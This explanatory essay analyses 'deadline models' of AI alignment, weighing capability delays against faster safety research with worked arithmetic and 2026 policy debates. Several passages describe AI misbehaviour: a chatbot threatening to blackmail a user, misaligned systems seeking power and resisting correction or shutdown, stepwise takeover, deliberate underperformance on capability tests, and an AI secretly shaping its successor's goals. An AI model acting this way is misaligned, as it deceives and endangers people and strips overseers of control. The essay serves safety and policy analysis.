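# Deadline models of AI alignment and the choice between delaying dangerous AI and speeding up safety research

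## What a deadline model claims and what it is used to decide

A deadline model of AI alignment is a simplified picture of AI development in which catastrophe follows unless researchers solve the alignment problem before AI capabilities reach a dangerous threshold. People mainly use it to choose between delaying dangerous AI and finishing safety research sooner, since most of those who want to lower the risk lack the money, staff or political capital to do both fully. The model measures both kinds of effort in years so that people can compare them.

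### Alignment, dangerous capability and catastrophe

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call an AI system aligned, roughly, if it acts as its users or designers intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a misaligned system as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Familiar cases are mild. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot produced messages threatening to blackmail, hack and ruin a user, which nobody had intended. The alignment problem is how to prevent such unintended behaviour in general, including in far more capable systems. The 2026 report leaves open whether existing lines of research will be enough as systems improve.

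Misalignment becomes a possible cause of catastrophe only when an AI system is capable enough to resist being corrected or switched off, and to take power from the people who would correct it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the standard reason for expecting a misaligned system to try this. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system whose goals conflict with human values may learn to seek them. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can act autonomously over long periods and is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. Superintelligence means AI well beyond that level. Anyone building a deadline model has to choose the level of capability at which the danger begins.

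"Catastrophe" has several definitions in this literature. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it as at least 100 million deaths, or something of comparable moral weight. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), focuses on loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a narrower definition, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The narrow definition fits a deadline model best. If people could recover from the failure and try again, missing the deadline might still be terrible, but they would get a second one.

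### Two races with separate finish lines

In the model, capabilities research and alignment research proceed at the same time. Capabilities research eventually produces the first AI system powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe, and alignment research eventually produces the ability to align that particular system. The outcome depends only on which comes first.

Comparing alignment and capabilities research by staff or number of good results therefore doesn't show which will finish first. Alignment research could have a hundredth of the staff and still finish first, if it had little enough work to do. It could also produce many good results on present-day models but finish second, because a method for keeping today's chatbots polite may be only a small part of the work needed.

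The model's boldest assumption, and the one that creates the deadline, is that catastrophe follows if capabilities research finishes first. Finishing alignment research first is necessary for a good outcome but not sufficient. Capabilities will keep improving after the threshold, and alignment methods that do not improve with them could fail later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list other dangers that do not depend on misalignment: a small group could use an aligned AGI to dominate the world, a state could start a war to stop a rival from getting one, and people could gradually hand over power to systems that each do exactly what someone asked.

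A condition that is necessary but not sufficient is worth studying because, if the world is on course to fail it, meeting the other conditions will not help. Someone who expects alignment research to finish well before the deadline will learn little from a deadline model and should probably worry about the other dangers on the list.

Three terms make the picture precise enough to calculate with. The *danger date*, C, is the date at which some AI system crosses the dangerous capability threshold. The *solution date*, A, is the date at which a method good enough to align such a system exists. The *gap*, G, is the solution date minus the danger date, in years:

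$$G = A - C$$

A positive gap means that the solution comes too late.

*AI 2040* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. If superintelligence is the dangerous threshold, the danger date is 2030 without their action and 2040 with it. Suppose researchers would have a good enough alignment method in 2034, a date invented for this example. Without the delay, the gap is 2034 − 2030 = 4, so the method arrives four years too late. With the delay, the gap is 2034 − 2040 = −6, so the method arrives with six years to spare. If instead the danger date stayed at 2030 and extra research brought the solution date forward to 2029 (also invented), the gap would be −1, and the method would arrive with a year to spare. Even the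 scenario's own two dates are not forecasts to rely on, because *AI 2040* is offered as a recommendation and not a prediction.

### Moving one date or the other

A deadline model helps people choose between two kinds of action, and the example contains both. A *capability delay* is an action that moves the danger date later, such as an international limit on the computing power that developers may use for training. *Safety acceleration* is an action that moves the solution date earlier, such as hiring more alignment researchers or giving them more computing power. Both make the gap smaller. Philanthropists, governments and researchers have to decide how to divide their limited money, political capital and time between the two.

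The case for delay starts from the fact that safety progress takes time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that developers will fail if they do not have enough time, at each stage, to make sure that the AIs of the next stage will not destroy humanity. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that automating alignment research is very important, because human researchers are scarce and slow. But automated researchers need time too, so the number of months available matters even if AIs do all of the work.

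Carlsmith then uses the point to criticize opponents of restraint who accept that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives only if it slows AI down considerably. In those scenarios, Carlsmith says, their plan amounts to dying. An opponent could reply that the scenarios aren't realistic, an objection Carlsmith sets aside without answering.

The argument seems right that safety depends partly on time, so a longer wait can be worth something even in a world full of fast automated researchers. It does not establish how much safety an extra year would add, or whether the effort needed to gain that year would do more good if spent on technical safety research. Carlsmith does not treat the argument as settling the second question, and rejects the view that people worried about AI should more or less give up on technical alignment work and campaign only for restraint.

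A delay also helps only if somebody uses the time. Carlsmith would use it mainly for alignment research on actual AI systems, much of it automated, which a shutdown of all AI development could rule out. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that people at current levels of intelligence cannot solve the alignment problem and want to use a pause to create more intelligent humans who can. Carlsmith estimates that the biological versions of that plan would take more than a decade. So two people can agree on the danger date and still want delays of very different lengths because they plan to solve the problem in different ways.

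The first system anywhere to cross the threshold sets the danger date, so one developer's caution may not move it at all. A developer in the lead can slow down and use its lead for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but this gains only as much time as the lead itself. If a developer drops out, the others continue. Delaying the danger date by years generally requires collective restraint, which is hard to arrange between rival countries.

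Avoiding a race to superintelligence may be less hopeless than people assume, because racing is not always a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In an example Carlsmith gives with made-up probabilities, the chance of extinction is 60 percent if your rival rushes to superintelligence first, 50 percent if you get there first, and 10 percent if neither side rushes. You have a reason to rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival is waiting, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and victory may well not be worth that. Both sides waiting is then a stable outcome, as is both sides rushing, and which one they reach depends a good deal on what each expects the other to do. Both governments have to believe in the danger, because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, a government that thinks the risk is imaginary will rush regardless.

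### Why the question is practical in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, and by September Fortune (2026) put the number above 1,300. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that progress. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they are asking for the option to slow down, not for a slowdown now. In the terms of a deadline model, the signatories want people to be able to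 move the danger date. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in a personal comment on the statement, writing that going slower would provide much-needed time but that no single actor is willing to stop alone.

The AI Futures Project had published its proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040 earlier the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Axios, in *First look*, that delay gives society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026), developers would pause in the mid-2030s at AIs around the level of top human geniuses, keep them in heavily guarded data centres, and set huge numbers of them to work on alignment. The year 2040 is a guess at when that work might be done. The post's author, who contributed some writing to the plan, would let the AIs take until 2100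 to prepare for superintelligence if they needed it, once trustworthy AIs were in place to prevent wars and broken agreements in the meantime. On that view, the danger date is no longer a fixed deadline, because people postpone it until the alignment problem is solved.

Much of the current disagreement is about the size of the gap, and few people involved claim that the solution date has already passed. In a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November,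 proposes principles for AI legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. Gan summarises Amodei's hope as a year or two of extra time for alignment and related work. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that a very small risk requires many years of slowdown, and that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. If Lifland is right, a delay of a year or two will not close the gap unless safety acceleration covers the rest.

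### The rival picture, and the steps in using a deadline model

The main alternative to a deadline model treats risk as accumulating over time. Gan works with a *hazard*, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet, which safety research gradually lowers. There is no single date by which the work must be finished, and a method that arrives late still prevents some of the remaining danger. (Gan's term "development deadline" refers to a limit on how long regulators may hold AI back.) Carlsmith's own view of restraint leans toward this alternative. Carlsmith wants safety standards that apply again at each new level of capability, rather than one pause that ends when somebody solves the problem.

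Anyone using a deadline model for a real choice has to first define the threshold for dangerous AI and the standard for an alignment solution, because neither date has a meaning without them. If both dates are known, comparing a year of delay with a year of safety acceleration is simple arithmetic. The comparison is harder when the dates are uncertain, and harder still when they move together. Slowing frontier AI may slow alignment research too, and if AI comes to do most of the research in both fields, a lag in alignment could become locked in. The timing of a delay also matters, because a year gained while the safety field is small may be worth less than a year gained after it has grown. The comparison then has to allow for the time between finding a solution and using it everywhere it is needed, and for the possibility that safety research achieves little. It makes sense to subtract the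 benefits that a delay postpones, and to ask what it would take to gain a year of each kind, only after these steps.

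## Choosing the dangerous threshold and the standard for a solution

Forecasts can shift by decades depending on how the milestone is defined. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that can do every human occupation. Estimates of the danger date and the solution date are sensitive to wording in the same way.

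### AI that automates AI research

Once AI can do AI research, it can help build its successors, and much more dangerous systems might follow within months. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had this acceleration in mind. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, recommends slowing development aggressively from roughly the "Automated Coder" milestone, when AI companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The project's team members have median forecasts for that milestone ranging from 2027 to 2030. The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, also matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, which makes human AI researchers obsolete.

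Automation comes in degrees, which makes the threshold hard to place. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation. By that definition, we have already passed the threshold. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes the opposite extreme, where models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

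Even a careful definition can be ambiguous. Anthropic set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", and later had to clarify the wording. Readers could take it to mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity may not double the rate of improvement, because researchers may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

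Forecasters also need a way to measure whether AI has reached the milestone. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project uses three measures: the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up software engineers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Nobody knows what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, so the project now prefers the speed-up. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes engineers twice as fast, that the amount by which this multiplier exceeds 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The project's full model puts the required speed-up at 32-fold in its median case, which would take about 25 months at the same growth rate, almost four months longer.

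A larger problem with setting the danger date at the automation of AI research is that automation isn't itself a catastrophe. An AI could write all of a company's code and still be unable to take power from anyone. The experts at CSET's workshop disagreed about how likely automation is to lead to dramatic acceleration and extreme risks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation but are less sure about its effects. Automated research is probably best treated as a warning that the danger date may be close, unless there is reason to think nobody could stop what follows.

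### AI that beats top experts at nearly everything

The AI Futures Project's "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is closer to what a takeover would require, since resisting correction might take hacking, persuasion and long-term planning as well as programming. But the definition is still loose. A commenter on the project's blog points out that it doesn't specify what "virtually" means, and an AI that failed at only a few tasks might be harmless or extremely dangerous, depending on which tasks.

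Choosing TED-AI instead of the Automated Coder as the dangerous threshold moves the danger date later, but it is hard to say by how much. In one worked example, the AI Futures Project assumes 1.5 years between the two at full speed. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within one year and a 60 percent chance within three.

The choice of threshold also changes how long a delay a policy appears to produce. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland projects that this would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and TED-AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's takeoff model and finds that the 60-day version would delay superintelligence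 by about four months. The wait applies to each new model, so the delays add up. Someone who puts the threshold at TED-AI will therefore credit the policy with roughly twice as much delay as someone who puts it at the Superhuman AI Researcher.

### The thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies have set their own thresholds and test their models against them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies, nine of which set capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework, for example, has two levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of severe harm and needs safeguards even during development.

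Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was close to a small deadline model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company defined capability levels, listed the protections each level required, and committed to pause if the protections weren't ready before its models reached the next level.

Most of these thresholds concern misuse, though. The most common threats in METR's comparison are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. METR lists misalignment or loss of control by name only for Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI. A company can meet its biological weapons standard by making a model refuse dangerous requests and protecting it from theft, without learning how to align a system that would try to escape.

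A deadline model that borrows one of these thresholds can set its danger date too early, as OpenAI's Astra model shows. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A danger date set by that threshold has therefore already passed, and the kind of catastrophe a deadline model describes has not followed. Crossing the threshold does not show that a model could take control from its developers and keep it, though the threshold may be a good one for deciding how to protect computer networks.

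### How the threshold changes the amount of alignment needed

A later threshold gives researchers more time but a harder problem, so moving the threshold later can make the gap larger or smaller. If the threshold is an Automated Coder, it might be enough to ensure that the AI works honestly and does not secretly shape its successor's goals, and human experts can still check much of its output. If the threshold is TED-AI, the overseers may be worse than the system at every task they check, so the alignment method has to work with far less help from them.

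For a model of irreversible catastrophe, the natural threshold is the first system that could permanently take power from people. The AI Futures Project notes that takeover would probably happen in steps. An early step might be a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data centre, and a late one might be the deaths of more than a billion people. Early steps are harder to define and agree on, but an early step is the better threshold because governments may lose the ability to intervene long before the late ones.

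A safety margin also makes sense because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and argues that slowing to 50 km/h is not enough and the driver has to stop. The comparison somewhat understates the value of capability tests, since OpenAI did get some warning about Astra. But tests can fail, for instance if a company deliberately makes its models underperform, and the AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree the Automated Coder has arrived, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones.

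### Whether anyone can "solve" alignment

Some AI safety researchers object to the idea of a solution date altogether. They compare AI to the first rocket to the Moon, which people would judge by whether it got there, not by whether engineers had "solved the rocket alignment problem" before launch. Similarly, they would judge an AI system by whether it goes on to do what people wanted. A mathematical proof that an AI is beneficial seems unlikely, and without one there will always be more work to do to make it reliable. Focusing on the first dangerous system may also be a mistake, since what matters may be how much of the world's AI-controlled resources end up serving human purposes.

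The objection is right that no single discovery is likely to end the problem, but a deadline model only needs a level of risk that people would accept. One suggestion is that alignment counts as solved when there is less than a 10 percent chance that AI kills more than a billion people within five years of the arrival of AGI. Let R(t) be the chance of catastrophe if somebody built the threshold system at time t, using the best alignment methods then available, and let r be the highest acceptable chance. The solution date is then

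$$A = \min\{t : R(t) \le r\}$$

Choosing an acceptable level of risk turns gradual progress into a solution date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk would be 50 percent at the start of 2027 and that research halves it every two years. The risk would fall to 10 percent after 2 × log₂ 5 ≈ 4.6 years, in the second half of 2031, and to 1 percent after 2 × log₂ 50 ≈ 11.3 years, in the first half of 2038. Two people who agree completely about the research could therefore put the solution date more than six years apart if one accepts a 10 percent risk and the other accepts only 1 percent.

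So the choice of r deserves as much argument as any forecast. Ten percent is very lenient by the standards of other technologies. US aviation rules, which the AI Futures Project uses for comparison, allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The project's own illustrative limit for AI companies is about 1 percent existential risk per company per month, which it calls "enormously high". If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent. Keeping the total under 10 percent would require a monthly limit of about 0.2 percent. Lifland wants a stricter standard than either limit and would hold back existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely.

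The "billion deaths within five years" part of the suggestion is also flawed, because alignment would count as solved if AI irreversibly took control of the world but killed nobody for six years. A better standard for a deadline model is a low enough chance of irreversible loss of human control, which matches the narrow definition of catastrophe.

The objection is still partly right. If risk falls smoothly, building the system a month before the solution date is only slightly worse than building it a month after, but in a deadline model the first is a catastrophe and the second is a success. This distortion matters little if the system is built several years before or after the solution date, but if the two dates are close, it is better to work with R(t) directly.

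### Common errors in setting the dates

The easiest mistake is to use a danger date for one system and a solution date for another. In this example the 1.5 years between the danger dates come from the AI Futures Project's illustration, and everything else is invented:

| System | Danger date | Solution date | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Coder | 2029.0 | 2028.0 | −1.0 |
| TED-AI | 2030.5 | 2032.0 | +1.5 |

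The method for TED-AI arrives a year and a half too late, but someone who combined the solution date for the Automated Coder with the danger date for TED-AI would get a gap of −2.5 years and conclude that there was plenty of time. The sign of this error is that the evidence for the solution date comes from tests on weaker systems than the one in the danger date. An analyst can check for it by naming the same system in both definitions.

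Another mistake is to change the definition of the threshold as AI approaches it. Forecasts of when AI will reach it should still change when evidence or methods improve. In the *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), for instance, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. These changes are easy to interpret because the milestone's definition stayed the same. The AI Futures Project had earlier forecast a somewhat stronger milestone, the superhuman coder. When it changed its model in 2025, it forecast that milestone with both the old and new models. The new model's date was about three to five years later, mostly because of better modelling of how AI speeds up research. Comparing the old model's date for the superhuman coder with the new model's date for the Automated Coder would have mixed a change of forecast with a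 change of definition.

Company thresholds are especially prone to this problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework after Astra neared the Critical level. Anthropic replaced its policy with a substantially different version in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. If the danger is still forecast to be two years away each time a system crosses the threshold, the threshold has probably been changed. There can be good reasons for such changes, but anyone making a forecast about "the Critical threshold" needs to specify which version they mean.

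Finally, people sometimes choose a standard for a solution that nobody could tell had been met. For example, experts could disagree about whether "we understand how to align superintelligence" is true. One proposal is to ask a panel of 15 recognised experts how confident they are that a method would make advanced AI good for humanity, and to accept the method if their average confidence is above, say, 85 percent. The AI Futures Project suggests something similar for risk, using a weighted average of estimates from outside assessors who have employee-level access to the companies, though it notes that an existing outside assessment by METR gives no numerical estimate of risk. Neither procedure guarantees that the experts are right, but both produce an answer that someone could forecast. If the people estimating a solution date cannot name any result that would persuade a reasonable sceptic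 that the solution had arrived, they should change the standard first.

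## When a year of delay is worth a year of safety acceleration

In a deadline model, moving the danger date a year later lowers the chance of catastrophe by exactly as much as moving the solution date a year earlier. This follows from the definition of the gap between the two dates, so it doesn't depend on a forecast of either one. It is much harder to tell whether a particular policy or grant will delay the danger date or bring the solution date forward by a year.

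### Why the two years are equal

Catastrophe follows when the gap, G = A − C, is positive. Suppose a capability delay moves the danger date d years later. The new gap is

$$A - (C + d) = G - d$$

If safety acceleration moves the solution date d years earlier instead, the new gap is

$$(A - d) - C = G - d$$

The gap shrinks by d years either way.

Uncertainty about the dates does not change this. Imagine a list of every way the future could go, each with its own solution date and danger date. A > C + d and A − d > C are the same inequality, so the delay and the acceleration fail in exactly the same futures, and the chance of catastrophe is the same:

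$$P(A > C + d) = P(A - d > C) = P(G > d)$$

The dates can be close together or far apart, and they can be correlated. The proof assumes only that each action moves its own date by d years in every future and does not change the other date.

A year of delay and a year of safety acceleration can be equal in value even when both are worthless. If the solution would come four years late, either one still leaves it three years late. If it would come six months late, either one prevents the catastrophe. Partial efforts add up, so six months of delay and six months of acceleration together close a one-year gap.

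Slowing everything down equally has no effect in this model, because the gap stays the same if both dates move a year later. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. According to *Differential progress*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, he offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. His two recommendations correspond to safety acceleration and capability delay.

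### What has to be true of the delay

In practice, a year of delay is worth a year of safety acceleration only if the delay does not affect safety progress, the delay lasts, and only the chance of catastrophe matters.

A slowdown can delay the solution date as well as dangerous AI, because it deprives safety researchers of better models to study. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 for roughly this reason. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he likens studying alignment risks in them to studying human psychology in bacteria.

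Whether a delay lasts depends on what developers do afterwards. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, considers whether AI progress follows some underlying curve, such as the amount of money available for hardware. If it does, pushing ahead now would force slower progress later, and powerful AI would arrive at the same time. By the same reasoning, developers who held back now could catch up later, and the net delay would be zero. Grace finds this plausible but thinks it could also be wrong.

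A pause can delay dangerous capabilities by much less than its announced length. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

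Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei proposed. Lifland projects that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four weeks. The shorter wait produces the longer net delay because it applies again to each new model.

A pause can also bring the solution date forward by more than it pushes the danger date back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If that brings the solution date forward by even a week, it closes more of the gap than the two or three days of delay.

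The condition that only the chance of catastrophe counts leaves out other effects of delay. A year of delay makes everyone wait a year longer for the benefits of advanced AI, while safety acceleration doesn't. But delay may also do more than allow extra research. Grace points out that relations between countries and public opinion can both change a lot in a year, and that people who gain one year may persuade others to grant them more. In the model, this last possibility is a delay of more than one year in some futures, so adding it as a separate benefit would count it twice.

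Finally, a deadline model assumes that there is no danger before the danger date. Gan instead uses a hazard, and distinguishes "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, from "state hazard", the danger of having existing models in use, which adds up for as long as people use them. A hazard of 0.12 over a year gives a 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent, chance of catastrophe within that year. If the models already in use were that dangerous, a year of delay would add a year of exposure to them, so a solution that came a year sooner would be worth more than the delay.

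### Two meanings of a year of faster safety progress

"A year of faster safety progress" could mean that the solution arrives a year sooner, or that research runs faster for a year. Only the first is equal to a year of delay.

Suppose safety research runs at m times its normal speed for D years and then returns to normal. In those D years it does the work of mD normal years, so the solution date moves earlier by

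$$(m - 1)D$$

years, provided that the work isn't finished before the D years are up. A grant that makes the whole field 20 percent faster for one year therefore brings the solution forward by 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. At that speed it takes five years of faster research to gain one year, and gaining a full year within a single year requires double speed. Anyone who counts one year of 20 percent faster research as equal to a year of delay has overstated its value fivefold.

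The term "one-year slowdown" is also ambiguous. If developers halve the speed of capabilities research for a year and then return to full speed, the danger date moves six months later. It moves a full year later only if capabilities research stops completely for that year.

### People, productivity and time

To see what it takes to move the solution date, it helps to treat research as a quantity of work that people do at some rate. In the simplest version, the work done is

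$$W = N \times p \times t$$

where N is the number of researchers, p is their average productivity and t is the time in years. Researchers solve the problem when W reaches a required total, R, which takes R/(Np) years. If p is 1 at today's average productivity, the unit of work is one researcher-year.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a solution needs 6,000 researcher-years, 1,000 people work on it, and the danger date is five years away. The field will need six years, so the gap is +1 year. By the danger date, the field will have done 5,000 researcher-years of work and will be 1,000 short.

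A year of delay closes the shortfall, since 1,000 × 6 = 6,000. So does a field that is 20 percent larger for all five years, since 1,200 × 5 = 6,000. Making the existing researchers 20 percent more productive for all five years would work equally well.

Now suppose nobody acts for four years. The field has done 4,000 researcher-years and has 2,000 left, but in the remaining year 1,000 people can do only half of that. The field must double immediately. A delay would still have to be only one year long. In general, with τ years left before the danger date, the field must grow to 1 + 1/τ times its size to gain the missing year:

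| Years left | Researchers needed | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1,200 | 20% |
| 3 | 1,333 | 33% |
| 2 | 1,500 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 200% |

Every row requires 1,000 extra researcher-years of work, but the number of people who must do it at once differs. The table leaves out training time, which makes late hiring look easier than it would be. If new researchers need six months of training, those hired with five years left have 4.5 useful years each, so 222 are enough. Those hired with one year left have only half a useful year each, so the field needs 2,000 of them and must triple in size. With six months left, new researchers would finish training too late to help.

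A delay avoids this problem because the people who would use the extra time are already working. Grace similarly argues that a year gained is eight billion extra person-years, so only a tiny part of it has to go to something useful. In the example, the year is worth 1,000 researcher-years because 1,000 people work on alignment. It would be worth twice as much if the field had already doubled, and nothing if nobody were working on alignment.

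A race does more damage than its effect on the danger date alone, because it reduces both factors in the product. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing shortens the time AI systems spend at each level of capability, so researchers make less safety progress before the next level arrives. Competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety and into capabilities. Suppose a race brings the danger date in the example forward from five years to four and cuts the number of safety researchers by a tenth. The field then does 900 × 4 = 3,600 researcher-years, and the shortfall grows from 1,000 to 2,400. The lost year accounts for 1,000 of the increase and the lost staff for the other 400.

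Productivity is the factor people know least about. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes, and cites Amodei's view that today's models make the research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Overestimating productivity can mean that a year of delay no longer prevents the catastrophe. If the researchers in the example are half as productive as the analyst assumed, they need 12 years, so the gap is seven years instead of one, and a year of delay only reduces it to six.

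Doubling the number of researchers may also less than double the speed of research, because some of them will duplicate each other's work. Suppose, to use another invented rule, that speed grows with the square root of the number of people. Making research 20 percent faster then takes 1.2² × 1,000 = 1,440 people, and doubling its speed takes 4,000. This makes the year of delay look better, and its advantage is largest when little time is left.

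### Work that extra staff cannot shorten

In a model with diminishing returns, a large enough field could still solve alignment in an afternoon. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, points out that standard models of economic growth share this assumption, and calls it implausible. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

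Research whose steps must follow one another is serial work. Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, describes an invented case in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish, however many people join in. The time to a solution then depends on the number of researchers as follows:

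| Researchers | Years if staff could share all the work | Years with the 25-year pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 200 | 5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 25 |

Forty people are enough to finish in 25 years. Four of them do the long pieces and the other 36 do the 180 short ones, five each. Hiring more people saves no time.

Soares uses the example to argue against researchers who admit that their work speeds up capabilities but defend it because it speeds up alignment more. If AGI is 26 years away and their work brings it two years closer, the long pieces will be unfinished when it arrives, even if the same work completed all 900 of the other person-years. If AGI were instead 24 years away, a single year of delay would make success possible, while hiring any number of additional researchers would not.

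If S is the length of the longest chain of steps, the time to a solution is at least

$$\max\left(\frac{R}{N p},\; S\right)$$

Suppose the longest chain in the earlier example of 6,000 researcher-years takes five and a half years. Making the field 20 percent larger would get the rest of the work done in five years, but the chain would still finish six months after the danger date. A year of delay would allow all the work to finish in time. If the longest chain took only four years, serial work would not affect the comparison.

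Getting a solution a year sooner is still worth a year of delay, but hiring more people may no longer achieve that. Funders could still speed up safety research by making sure somebody starts on the longest chain of steps now, and better tools could make each step faster. Researchers might also find a way to split a step between several people, which is the subject of the LessWrong discussion *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*.

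How much of alignment research is serial is disputed. Soares thinks that observing how existing systems behave is fairly easy to divide up, but that theoretical work is much harder to divide because it needs the right concepts first. A field may even have to train a new generation on a flawed framework before anyone sees what is wrong with it. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a crash programme could produce AGI, describes similar limits on what money can do. Large sums speed up a project much less when one sub-problem has to wait for another or when each test takes a long time.

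Some alignment researchers add that the field's leading thinkers rarely speed each other up, because each new one tends to start a separate approach. Starting more approaches can still bring a solution sooner, but only because they would differ in length. Trying several raises the chance that one is short. Suppose each approach is equally likely to take any time between 10 and 50 years, independently of the others. On average, one approach takes 30 years, the fastest of three takes 20, and the fastest of seven takes 15. The first two additional approaches save ten years, and the next four save only five more.

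One commenter on Soares's note objected that engineering is much easier to divide up than theory, as the rapid technological progress of wartime shows. The reply was that engineers can divide up a job only after somebody has worked out what the job is, and that alignment had not reached that stage. Whether this reply succeeds depends largely on what counts as a solution. Another commenter suggested that a practical craft of alignment, without a full theory, might be good enough for AIs up to a certain level, which could then help to align the next ones. A deadline model allows for this because it only needs a method for the first dangerous system. However, if that system is much more capable than the people overseeing it, the craft may stop working too early.

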